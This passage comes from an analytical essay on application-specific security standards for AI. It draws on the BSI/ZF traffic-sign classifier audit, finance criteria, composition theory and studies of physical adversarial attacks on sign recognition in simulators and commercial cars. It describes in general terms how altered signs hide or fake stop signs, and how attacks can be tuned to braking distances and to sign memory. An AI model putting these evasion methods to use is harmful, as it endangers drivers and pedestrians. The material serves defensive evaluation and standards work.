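If the car encounters 20 signs an hour, one mistake in a hundred gets through, and the tolerance is one uncaught mistake in 1,000 hours, the classifier's error rate *p* can be at most 0.5%, so it needs 99.5% accuracy. If the map is out of date and one mistake in ten gets through, the classifier needs 99.95% accuracy. The classifier and its weaknesses are the same in both cases, but the change elsewhere in the car reduces the allowed error rate to a tenth of what it was.

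This calculation works for rain, which falls on signs regardless of their importance, but it works badly for attacks. A vandal may pick the one sign before a sharp bend, and a low average error rate doesn't protect the driver who reaches it. For attacks, engineers would do better to base the threshold on the effort needed to make the car do something dangerous, such as how much of a sign an attacker has to cover or how many attempts it takes.

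Even without an attacker, a classifier can have a high average accuracy and still fail on whole types of sign. The sample probably had 60 pictures of each of the 43 types, since 43 times 60 is 2,580. If so, a classifier could misread every picture of a stop sign and of three other types and still pass with 90.7%. Someone who knows the roads has to decide which types of sign need their own pass mark.

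### A requirement that needed none

Another requirement is that the training, test and evaluation datasets must be independent of each other. It is number 14 in von Twickel's slides on the audit, where it is marked "No specification required," and number 30 in the conference paper. The auditors read the code and documentation, saw that the developers had split the data into three separate sets before training, and passed the classifier.

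| Requirement | What the auditors had to add | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed worst-case error, rain | Heavy rain; accuracy above 90% | 78.72% correct | Fail |
| Allowed worst-case error, attack | Type and strength of attack; accuracy above 90% | 21.40% correct | Fail |
| Independent datasets | Nothing | Code, documentation and data | Pass |
| Explained decisions | Which features should matter; a method of explanation | Heat maps for 60 pictures of each sign type | Pass |

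A bank could apply the rule on independent datasets to its loan records without rewording it, but an auditor would still need some knowledge of the data. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against putting pictures from one video scene into both the training and the test set, because they are nearly identical. In a bank, the equivalent might be two applications from the same customer. The team rated the effort of adapting this requirement to another use as minor, and the effort of adapting the worst-case requirement as major.

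Some requirements do transfer well between uses, but that doesn't mean they protect against attacks. Testing on independent datasets lets a developer trust the accuracy figure, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using tape to fool the classifier. The classifier that passed this requirement got four out of five pictures wrong under attack.

The requirement on explained decisions lies in between. The auditors required the classifier to base its decisions on a sign's symbol, colour or shape, and then used a method that highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. The classifier passed because the highlights were in the middle of the pictures. This is a rather easy test, since each picture had already been cropped around a sign. The BSI has since become more cautious about such methods. Its *Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2025 white paper on the problems that arise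 when assessors rely on explanations computed after the fact.

The audit's published account covers only these three of the 50 requirements, so we can't tell how many of the others need a number from the application.

### What the follow-up project produced

A second project, AIMobilityAudit, was under way by June 2023. Von Twickel said then that it would use more complex systems, apply the requirements to industry-grade products, test how well current defences work, and produce a technical guideline for vehicle approval. B2B Cyber Security, a trade news site, reported that the project would also develop concrete test criteria.

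The project seems to have produced mainly a procedure. *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, an article by the consultancy Advisori based on BSI analyses, says that the project developed a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria for AI systems, and that significant gaps remain in standards and in requirements that an assessor can verify. The article gives no scores for the industry-grade systems. In January 2025 the BSI submitted *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to a UN working party on automated vehicles, and the document's title and timing suggest that it came from the project. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists it under AI in vehicles among the papers for that month's meeting in Geneva.

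A guideline can explain how to derive requirements without listing them. Engineers working on lane keeping and on sign reading could follow the same steps and arrive at different attacks and different pass marks. This approach fits the problem the first audit had with its 90% figure, because a good procedure can require someone to justify the number without fixing it in advance for every car.

### A second sector: finance

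The same chain gives different results for a model that helps a bank decide on loans. Suppose a broker who submits many applications learns which answers raise the score. The broker can exaggerate an applicant's income or change the stated purpose of the loan, but can't edit a credit agency's records. The bank would lose money on loans that people don't repay. A requirement might therefore limit how far the score can move when only the unverified answers change. To test it, an auditor could take applications the bank had refused, alter those answers, and count how many the model now approves.

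The limit on the attacker was a distance between pixels in the sign audit, but here it is a list of fields on a form. Both are evasion attacks, but a test designer who knew only the general idea of an evasion attack wouldn't know which fields the bank checks.

The BSI has published a catalogue of test criteria for AI systems in the financial sector. *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a description by the consultancy d-fine, lists almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including security and robustness, data quality, governance and fairness. The catalogue also covers suitable testing methods and supporting tools. Fairness was outside the scope of the vehicle audit, but it is hard to leave out of a catalogue for systems that may decide who gets a loan.

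usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, from a security consultancy, explains that the catalogue turns the abstract requirements of the EU's AI Act into a testing framework for banks and other financial firms. It combines checks on procedures with technical tests, and calls for regular audits.

A single bank system probably won't need every criterion in full. A model that approves loans and one that sorts customers' letters can face almost entirely different attackers, even at the same bank. An auditor therefore has to ask early on what the system decides, whose data it uses and whether it keeps learning in service. The answers shorten the list of criteria, much as the risk levels did for the sign assistant. But a sector is a broad category, so even someone using a catalogue written for finance still has to work out how some of it applies to their system.

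### The costs of writing for one use at a time

The first drawback is the time this work takes. According to B2B Cyber Security, the preparatory project took the BSI and ZF twelve months. Its final results appeared in December 2022, and the guideline reached the UN working party two years later. The UN's own work is slower. In January 2026, its group on AI in vehicles was still working on definitions and a repository of use cases, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* shows.

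Experts are also scarce. More than 570 of them, in nine working groups, contributed to DIN and DKE's *Standardization Roadmap AI* (2023), a German plan covering medicine, transport, financial services and other areas. The roadmap identifies what to standardise, and writing the standards takes further work.

The number of documents grows quickly. The BSI and ZF found ten functions to compare in driving alone. If all 50 requirements applied to every function, auditors would have to consider 500 combinations. Many would take minutes, as the requirement on independent datasets might, but a requirement like the worst-case one needs a separate condition, number and justification for each function. The car industry also uses AI in quality management, and VDA's *AI in QM Yellow Volume* (2026) gives a separate approval procedure for it, including for cameras that inspect parts. A camera that looks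 for defects in the factory and one that reads road signs from the finished car may use very similar models but fall under different documents.

Some products will fall between categories, however finely committees divide the field. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (2026) points out that transport systems now connect general-purpose AI with embedded safety components. A voice assistant built on a language model might answer questions about restaurants and also change the route or driving mode. A standard for sign readers wouldn't apply to it, and one for office chatbots would probably omit its effects on the car. Its developer would have to combine parts of several standards or wait for a new one.

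Overlapping rules can lead to the same requirement being tested twice. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, objects to such double testing in the approval of self-driving vehicles in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026). The federal motor transport authority checks the vehicle, and the approval of its operating area can then require evidence on identical requirements. Bitkom wants the second check limited to whether the infrastructure is suitable. This would save its members money, so its claim that the duplication adds no safety needs independent support. Repeating a test can be worthwhile if the streets differ from those in the first test.

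Companies that sell in several countries also have to follow several timetables. Audi's *Automotive Security* (2025) compares UN Regulation 155 with the Chinese standard GB 44495-2024. For new registrations of already approved vehicle types, the UN regulation applied from July 2024 and the Chinese standard applies from January 2028. Both cover vehicle security in general, but separate AI standards for each function could multiply the timetables companies have to follow.

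Test requirements can also conflict. If one standard requires high clean accuracy and another requires high resistance to attack, a supplier might have to sell two versions of what used to be a single classifier, because adversarial training trades some clean accuracy for resistance.

Reusing evidence could reduce some of this. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) recommends certifying a well-defined AI component under SESIP, a scheme that supports certification by composition, in which the assessor of a larger product can build on the component's result. This would work well for protection of the model file or the update mechanism, but less well for a misreading rate, because an acceptable rate for one car may be ten times too high for another, as the calculation above showed.

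Without application-specific standards, people duplicate work by separately translating general requirements into specific ones. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) maps the AI Act's duties to controls and tests, and tries the result on a car system. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* turns the Act's articles into requirements for transport, including documented adversarial testing. Zafar, Kelly and colleagues (2025) also examined road vehicles under the Act, found gaps, and called for more sector-specific guidelines. These three teams did overlapping work within about two years, and carmakers' lawyers have presumably repeated some of it.

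### When the use changes after approval

An application-specific approval is only as good as its description of the application. One way that description can go out of date is that the developer retrains the model on new pictures, which changes the component but not its use. UN recommendations on AI in vehicles from June 2024 (also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs) address this kind of change. Under these, software updates from AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. Someone has to decide what "significantly" means, and a retrained classifier may have new blind spots even if its average accuracy is the same.

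In the second, the model stays the same but its job changes. Suppose a carmaker approves the sign assistant as a display, and a later update connects it to the cruise control. Comparing the model files would show no difference, and the old test results would still be true. But the 90% that seemed good enough for a dashboard symbol would now allow the car to act on a wrong reading of one sign in ten. To catch this, the approval has to record what the output is for, and the carmaker has to reassess the harm, the attacker and the threshold whenever the output is newly connected to the brakes or the accelerator.

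## The argument that security cannot be judged apart from use

If connecting an unchanged sign reader to the cruise control can make it unacceptable, then perhaps nobody can call a model secure without saying what it is for. This thought leads quickly to a general case against standards that cover every use. Written out, the case has four steps:

1. Security means preventing an attacker from causing harm.
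2. The possible harms, the likely attackers and the errors people can tolerate all depend on the use.
3. So no AI component is secure in itself.
4. So a standard that ignores the use can't be effective.

The second step is mostly right. The first and third need repair, and the conclusion doesn't follow even after they get it.

### Breaches and harms

The usual definitions of security don't mention harm. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how organisations report AI security incidents, cites ISO's definition of security as the preservation of a system's confidentiality, integrity, availability, accountability, authenticity and reliability. By that definition, a stranger who swaps the photo album's model file has breached its security even if every picture is still sorted into the right folder.

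According to Bieringer and colleagues, draft standards for reporting AI incidents in general build on a 29-field form from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The form has fields for who was harmed and the kind of harm, but none for an attacker.

An engineer can look for a breach without knowing what harm would follow, much as a bank can see that someone has forced a safe-deposit box without knowing what was in it. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that people only care about breaches because they tend to lead to harm, but this supports the first step only as a claim about why security matters.

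### What the use decides

Bieringer and colleagues illustrate the need for the second step with an attack that makes a vision system confuse red with green. The attack is far more dangerous to a self-driving car than to a supermarket checkout that recognises apples.

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) study the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems be robust. They argue that "robust" means little until someone specifies "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

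"Robustness of what" refers to the aspect of performance that has to stay stable. Two such aspects are *precision*, the share of the items a system selects that belong in the selection, and *recall*, the share of the items that belong there that the system selects. A filter that picks out videos suitable for children needs high precision, because showing something violent is worse than leaving out a harmless cartoon. A shop that wants to spot shoplifters may prefer high recall and accept some false alarms. An attack that moderately lowered recall without affecting precision would be a nuisance for the video filter but would defeat the purpose of the shop's system.

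"Robustness to what" refers to the disturbances the system has to withstand. A self-driving car has to cope with deliberate manipulation, while an epidemiologist's model of how a virus spreads may not need to.

Tamponi and colleagues also compare two published studies of image classifiers that detect disease. In the first, researchers ran six kinds of evasion attack, each at three strengths, on a classifier that looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides. In the second, researchers trained a classifier to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays, without any attacks. Tamponi and colleagues take this as evidence that similar uses can need very different tests. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because it shows what two research teams chose to study. Someone could tamper with an X-ray too, and the kidney team also trained and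 tested on slides from different sources.

By their own analysis, much depends on the technology. They say that the use case, the data and the model determine which disturbances are relevant. Someone who studies components can largely examine the last two. Noise, blur and bad weather affect photographs, and typos and swapped words affect text, whatever the use. An analyst can list these disturbances from the type of data, and someone who knows the use can then remove the irrelevant ones and decide how much disturbance to allow for.

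### A defence that helps one product and hurts another

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how much can turn on the use. Suppose a filter screens inputs before they reach a model. It cuts the success rate of attacks from 40% to 10%, but raises the share of honest inputs that the system wrongly rejects from 1% to 5%. A successful attack costs 10 units and a false rejection costs 1. If *a* of every 1,000 inputs are attacks, *s* is the success rate and *f* the rate of false rejections, the loss is

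$$L = 10 \times s \times a + f \times (1000 - a)$$

| Attacks per 1,000 inputs | Loss without the filter | Loss with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 + 9 = 409 | 100 + 45 = 145 |
| 1 | 4 + 9.99 = 13.99 | 1 + 49.95 = 50.95 |

The filter is the same in both rows, but it cuts the loss by almost two thirds for a product under heavy attack and more than triples it for one that attackers mostly ignore. The two options lead to equal losses at about 13 attacks per 1,000 inputs.

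Whether the filter is worth having depends as much on the harm each error does as on how often attacks occur. Even with one attack per 1,000 inputs, it would be worth having if a successful attack did more than about 133 times as much harm as a false rejection. The difference in harm might be that large for a car, but it is hard to imagine for a photo album.

The calculation treats each attack as a single attempt, which makes the filter look more effective than it is. An attacker who can try five times, with an independent 10% chance each time, gets through at least once in 41% of cases, roughly the same chance as a single attempt without the filter. A harasser uploading pictures to a social network can keep trying, whereas a vandal with a road sign gets less feedback and fewer chances. So a filter that lets through 10% of attempts provides a different level of security in each product.

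### Can a component be secure in itself?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) defend something close to the third step in *AI safety is not a model property*. In their best example, phishing, someone asks a language model for an email about an urgent deadline, with a link for the recipient to click. The link might lead to a project plan or to a page that steals passwords. The person doesn't have to include the page in the request, so the model can't distinguish the two cases. To ensure that the model never helped with phishing, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

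The argument is strong for misuse like the phishing case, where the attacker is the model's own user and the model is working as its developer intended. Narayanan and Kapoor limit the essay mainly to this kind of misuse, and think their argument applies "less strongly" to adversarial inputs such as prompt injection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse requests for them. Intimate images of adults are a harder case, because a model can't know whether the person shown has consented. Many developers refuse all such requests anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the tradeoff is worthwhile, since wrongly refusing a nude image does little harm. By the same calculation as for the filter, refusing all emails would be hard to justify, because millions of people want them and wrong refusals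 would do a lot of harm.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a short reply to the essay, Cullen (2024) argues that some measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, so blanket statements in either direction don't help. That seems right, though it leaves open how to decide which level each measure belongs to.

Researchers have tried to guarantee that a model will itself resist evasion attacks. A *certified* classifier comes with a proof that no change to a given input smaller than some radius can alter the label. Depending on the method, the proof is exact or holds with high probability, and it covers every method of searching for such a change, including those not yet invented. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025; a different Cullen) argue that this doesn't yet make a model secure. The certificate guarantees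 a stable label, which doesn't help if the label is wrong or if the attacker altered the picture before the classifier received it. They give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same answer, with the same confidence, for everything, and so gets a certificate for every input even though it is useless.

The radius also depends on how one measures a change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and a certificate covers all changes up to a Euclidean distance of 1 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Shifting every number by one step out of 255, which hardly anyone would notice, gives a distance of

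$$\frac{\sqrt{150528}}{255} \approx 1.52$$

and so falls outside the certificate. Rotating the picture slightly may fall outside it too. Cullen and colleagues therefore want researchers to design certificates around the attacker that a given application faces. They accept that a partial guarantee can still improve security, but worry that a company that hears the word "guarantee" will drop its other protections.

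Cryptography offers a counterexample to the third step. In *Universally Composable Security*, Canetti (2001) first describes an ideal process for a task, in which everybody gives their inputs to a perfectly trustworthy party, who returns the correct outputs. A protocol is secure if any damage an attacker can do to it could also be done to the ideal process. The definition includes an *environment*, which stands for everything outside the protocol, such as other protocols, their attackers and human users, and which can exchange information with the attacker at any moment. Canetti proves that if no environment can distinguish the real protocol from the ideal process with more than negligible probability, the protocol stays secure inside any larger system, including systems that nobody considered when analysing it.

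So a component can be secure in itself, in quite a demanding sense. But the method needs an exact description of the ideal process, and nobody has one for a sign classifier. The trustworthy party would have to give the right answer for every possible picture, including one of half a sign in fog. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) note in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that developers typically train neural networks on labelled examples without any formal requirements.

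The third step is therefore too strong. A more careful version is that nobody can judge whether a component is secure *enough* without knowing its use, and that nobody can yet prove much about most learned models in isolation.

### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

"Ineffective" can mean insufficient or useless. Even the careful version of the argument gives good reason to think only that standards which ignore the use are insufficient. Showing that they are useless would require every general measure to protect the system by rejecting honest inputs, as the filter in the calculation did, and many measures don't.

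A product can check that a model file is unaltered before loading it. The developer computes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The product then computes the fingerprint again and refuses the file if it doesn't match. An intact file always matches, so the check never rejects a legitimate photograph or loan application, and *f* in the formula doesn't rise. A product that attackers ignore loses almost nothing by having the check, which requires only some engineering work and a short delay when the product starts.

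The check can't detect a backdoor planted before the developer signed the file. It also leaves the product's designers to decide what happens after a mismatch. The album can show an error message, while a car may have to drive without its sign reader and tell the driver.

Some evidence suggests that specialists value measures of this kind. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most important areas for work on AI security, which more than 20 people from industry, government and research helped to identify and rank. Its fourth priority is hardware that shields a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), code and data while the model runs, and its eighth is a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing the weights. Neither depends on what the model does. The ranking records opinions rather than measured reductions in attacks, and some of the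 authors work for companies that sell related services. It also concerns the most advanced models. A measure can work in every use but be worth its price in only a few. Special hardware, for example, would cost far too much for a model used on a holiday album.

### Three classes of requirement

One way to sort requirements is to take each one written for one product, apply it to a completely different product, and see what has to change. Some requirements need no change, some keep their wording but need a new value, and for others the thing to be measured doesn't exist in the new product.

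| Class | Examples | What the use must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of use | Verify the model file before loading it; give each model version an identifier | Nothing |
| General in form, with a value from the use | Limit queries per account; keep the error rate under a stated attack below a maximum | The limit, and often the attack or the measure of error |
| Definable only for a use | Keep a taxiing aircraft within 8 metres of the centre line; limit how far a loan score moves when only unverified answers change | The quantity to be measured, as well as its limit |

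Bieringer and colleagues suggest the version identifier so that anyone reusing a model can trace a reported weakness to its source. They also suggest an *AI bill of materials*, a list of the models and data inside a product. A bank and a toy maker could keep such a list in the same format.

Much of what people argue about probably falls in the middle class of requirements, which includes the worst-case requirement in the BSI and ZF audit. For these requirements, a general standard can specify the procedure and leave the value open. Tamponi and colleagues report a similar approach in the European Commission's request for standards under the AI Act. Where a standard can't cover every purpose, the Commission expects it to offer at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them.

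Adding a phrase such as "appropriate to its use" doesn't move a requirement into the first row of the table, because somebody still has to specify what is appropriate.

### Models with no fixed use

The developer of a general-purpose model could object that this argument assumes a use that can be described. A large language model may be used to summarise court judgments, tutor children and write software, and its developer can't list these uses in advance. Bieringer and colleagues observe that AI components are more versatile than ordinary software libraries, citing the Llama language models, which others have adapted for medical applications. If security depends on use, the developer seems to have nothing to assess.

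The objection is strong against standards written one use at a time, because a committee that began with the known uses of a popular language model would never finish. But most deployments have a specific use. A hospital that adapts a model to summarise patients' notes knows who will read the summaries and what a wrong dose would do. So the developer can meet the requirements that don't depend on use and publish test results with the exact conditions of each test. The hospital can then choose the limits and add requirements specific to patients' notes.

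This division fails if each side thinks the other is responsible. Bieringer and colleagues cite research showing that teams often assume security is another team's job, and they expect AI to make this worse because nobody has settled which team handles what. The hospital may also lack the staff or the access to the model needed for a proper assessment.

It also leaves out the chatbot that a developer offers directly to the public, where the use is whatever people type. The developer can at least say that anybody may open an account, that some users will be hostile, and that the answers go to a person rather than to a machine. This description is thin, but it is enough to choose some defences. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to review an account after hundreds of queries than to judge each query alone. A company that hosts the model can do that without predicting what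 its users will want.

### Contracts between components

A supplier who doesn't know how a component will be used can still make a conditional promise about it. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) calls such a promise a *contract*. It states which properties the component is guaranteed to have, and under what assumptions about its surroundings. A supplier of sign classifiers might promise an error rate of at most 2%, provided that the camera has a certain resolution and no more than 5% of the sign is covered. A carmaker could then check the camera and estimate how often people cover more of a sign, without examining the model itself. If this worked generally, it would settle much of the dispute, because suppliers could analyse each component once and customers would only have to check the conditions.

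Păsăreanu and colleagues built a contract of this kind from the other end. Their system steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network looks at camera pictures and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points, and a controller steers accordingly. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it. The team left the network out, modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion, and computed every sequence of estimates that would keep the aircraft safe. The reasoning follows a rule:

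$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P \rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A \rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P \rangle}$$

Here *M*₁ is the controller with the aircraft, *M*₂ is the camera with the network, *P* is the safety property and *A* is the contract. If *M*₁ satisfies *P* whenever *A* holds, and *M*₂ always satisfies *A*, then the two together satisfy *P*.

The resulting contract allows some mistakes. When the aircraft is far to one side and pointing further outwards, the network may wrongly report either that the aircraft is on the centre line or that it is pointing straight ahead, because the controller still turns it back. If the network makes both mistakes, the controller steers straight ahead and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. A general accuracy test would count all these errors alike.

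The second half of the rule requires proof that the network always satisfies the contract. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely. They propose using the contract to monitor the network's estimates while the aircraft moves. In their probabilistic analysis, the chance that the network breaks the contract at some point approaches certainty as the journey gets longer, so the designers also need a safe response for when it does. The network's developer could work from this contract without knowing anything about taxiways, but somebody had to derive it from the aircraft.

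Guarantees that hold for separate parts may also fail when the parts are connected. SoS-VO's *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies* reports that attackers have exploited interactions between parts in web browsers and network protocols. Cryptographers encountered this problem early. Canetti lists definitions of security for encryption, key exchange and other tasks that considered only a single run of one protocol and proved inadequate in more complex settings. Some protocols that satisfy an earlier general definition become insecure when just two copies run at once under a coordinated attack.

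Whether a guarantee survives when components are combined depends partly on what kind of property it is. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, explains that general theories of composition exist for *safety* properties (something bad never happens) and *liveness* properties (something good eventually happens). An observer can judge these one run at a time, for example by checking whether the aircraft left the taxiway. The general theories don't cover the many security properties that depend on comparing runs. To know whether an outsider can deduce a secret, one has to compare the actual run with other possible runs and check whether they would have looked the same from outside.

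Researchers have therefore had to check each security property separately to see whether it survives composition. According to Mantel, some restrictions on the flow of information survive any composition, while others survive only if designers limit how the parts connect, for example by letting information pass from the first component to the second but never back. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, found that two systems can each meet a condition enforced by several practical programming tools and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel. Mantel also shows that a combined system can have security properties that nobody proved for its parts, most simply when the part with the secrets has no connection to the part that outsiders can see.

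For AI agents, Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the problem to three capabilities. One agent has capability *u*₁, another has *u*₂, and having both makes a forbidden capability *f* possible. If cl(*X*) is everything reachable from a set *X*, then

$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

For instance, one agent might read customers' records but be unable to send anything out, while another sends email but sees no records. Each passes inspection on its own, but together they can leak the records.

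Spera, who has a provisional patent on a method for checking such systems, admits that the underlying mathematics isn't new. In a sample of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one capability at once. The structure is therefore common in ordinary work, but the figure doesn't measure how often it leads to harm. The result is less discouraging than the paper's title, because a computer can quickly work out everything the combined system can reach if it has a complete list of capabilities and of what they make possible together. The hard part is compiling that list, which requires looking at the whole product.

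Groups of language models can fail even when no model has a forbidden capability. *Position* (2026) reports that when models deliberated in turn or pooled their answers, the results varied dramatically with the order in which the models responded, and early judgements spread whether or not they were correct. A contract for one model that didn't specify its place in the order would not cover this.

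Franco and Gershenson (2026) make the strongest version of this argument in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe then means predicting whether the first program will finish, and no algorithm can do that for every program. An algorithm can answer the question if the agent's memory and running time are limited, but no known algorithm for this class of problems stays fast as the agents get larger.

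The proof rules out a method that works for all agents, but a particular agent could still be shown to be safe. The proof also gives no direct support to application-specific standards, since knowing what an agent is for doesn't make an unpredictable program predictable. Knowing the use can, however, help a developer decide which abilities to remove. If an assistant only has to look up train times, the developer can remove its ability to run programs, including the dangerous one.

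## Evidence from driving systems

Traffic sign recognition is a good test of these arguments because researchers have attacked it in isolated models, in simulated driving systems and in cars on sale to the public. Attacks that score highly on an isolated model often have no effect on a car, though occasionally a low-scoring attack works on a car every time.

### From the camera to the brakes

A conventional self-driving system works in stages. The camera takes perhaps 20 pictures a second, and a *detector* marks the signs, cars and people in each one. A *tracker* links these detections over time, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

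The tracker can tolerate detector errors. It typically accepts an object once the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after the detector has missed it in several more. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested three published tracker settings. Under the most tolerant one, the tracker accepts a stop sign after four frames and drops it only after the detector has missed it in 40 consecutive frames, or for about two seconds.

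The brakes limit which errors matter. A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a rate *a* needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 mph (13.4 metres a second), braking hard at 6 metres per second squared, that is about 15 metres. Any closer, and it's too late for the car to stop in time even if the detector finds the sign. Far enough away, the detector can't make out the sign anyway. An attacker who wants the car to run a stop sign has to hide it in the stretch between.

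Errors can also grow as they pass from one component to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misread traffic light that leads to a wrong path and then a collision. The tracker can amplify a mistake too, since false detections of a sign in a few frames may be enough to establish it as a tracked object.

### Tests in simulators

For years, few researchers tested attacks or defences on a whole driving system. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the AI in self-driving systems, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) counted 63 attacks and defences in 53 papers. Only 16 of the 63 were tested on a whole system. For camera-based object detection, the most popular target, the share was 7.4%, compared with 100% in research on attacking drones. Whole-system tests were rare partly because a suitable self-driving vehicle cost about $250,000.

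The survey also includes a simulator test of three published attacks that hide stop signs, run in 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. All three fooled the detector about as well as originally reported. Two never made the car cross the stop line, and the third did so only at 10 mph.

Wang and colleagues found the same in 2023 with a more careful set-up. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them from the road at distances from 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found them. They fed those detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller. The strongest attack made the detector it targeted miss the sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over nine distance bands, but no attack caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

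The detection rates for the strongest attack help to explain this.

| Distance | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m (five bands) | 0% | 0.1% or less |

The attack lowered the detection rate only within 10 metres, which is about the distance the car needs to stop even at 25 mph. The attack's average score was 71.2%, but by the same average the detector missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time. Most of the attack's score came from distances at which this detector couldn't find any stop sign.

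The team then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances at which the car still has to decide whether to stop, which raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points on average. One redesigned attack made the car run the stop sign in every trial at 35 mph, although its average score on frames was only 62.3%, lower than the score of the original attack, which had achieved nothing. The two attacks targeted different detectors, but the comparison still shows that the average score is a poor predictor of what the car will do.

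Attacks that work on isolated models sometimes also work in the full system. When the same team simulated a published attack that hides pedestrians, the original version caused collisions in about 47% of runs and the redesigned version in about 82%.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that altered speed limit signs could consistently fool one commercial car in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as the 2023 simulations, tested four car models from popular brands, all from 2023 or 2024.

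The team put up stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park and drove past them at 5 mph. It reproduced three published attacks that hide signs from cars, each in two versions prepared on different models. The models were public ones because an attacker wouldn't normally have access to a carmaker's own model. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the others only one, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, and the team tested each three times.

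The cars displayed ordinary signs correctly in every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks carried over from one model to another.

The published scores didn't even rank the attacks correctly. The attack with the highest score, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

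The study ran each combination only three times, which is too few to distinguish an attack that never works from one that works a tenth of the time. It counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign, so it didn't test whether any car would brake. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure includes all the sales of five brands. They tested one model from each of four brands, and listed the fifth only to keep the cars anonymous.

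### Cars that remember signs

The team suspected that something after the detector was protecting the cars. To test this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds, but these cars kept it in memory until they had passed its position.

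Suppose a car's approach to a sign consists of *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to store what it detects. If an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability *x*, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{hide a real sign}) = x^m \qquad P(\text{fake a sign}) = 1-(1-x)^m$$

An attacker must succeed in every stretch to hide a sign, but in only one to fake a sign. With *x* at 50% and five stretches, the attacker would hide a real sign 3.1% of the time and fake one 96.9% of the time. A test on separate frames would give both attacks a 50% success rate.

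The researchers applied a fuller version of this formula to two attacks from one earlier paper, assuming the attacker knows the model's internals. The hiding attack fooled the detector in 87.1% of frames, but its estimated success against a car with memory was 45.1%. The faking attack fooled the detector only about a third as often, but its estimated success against the car was 87.6%. Anyone using the frame scores to decide which attack to defend against first would have chosen the wrong one.

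The formula also suggests that attacks were harder in the car park than they would be at road speeds. If a car needs one second to store a sign, it has about 13 chances over a 30-metre approach at 5 mph, but only about two at 35 mph. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time in each one-second interval would hide the sign in about 5% of the slow approaches and 65% of the fast ones. The attacks' low success rate in the car park may therefore overstate how safe these cars are on a road.

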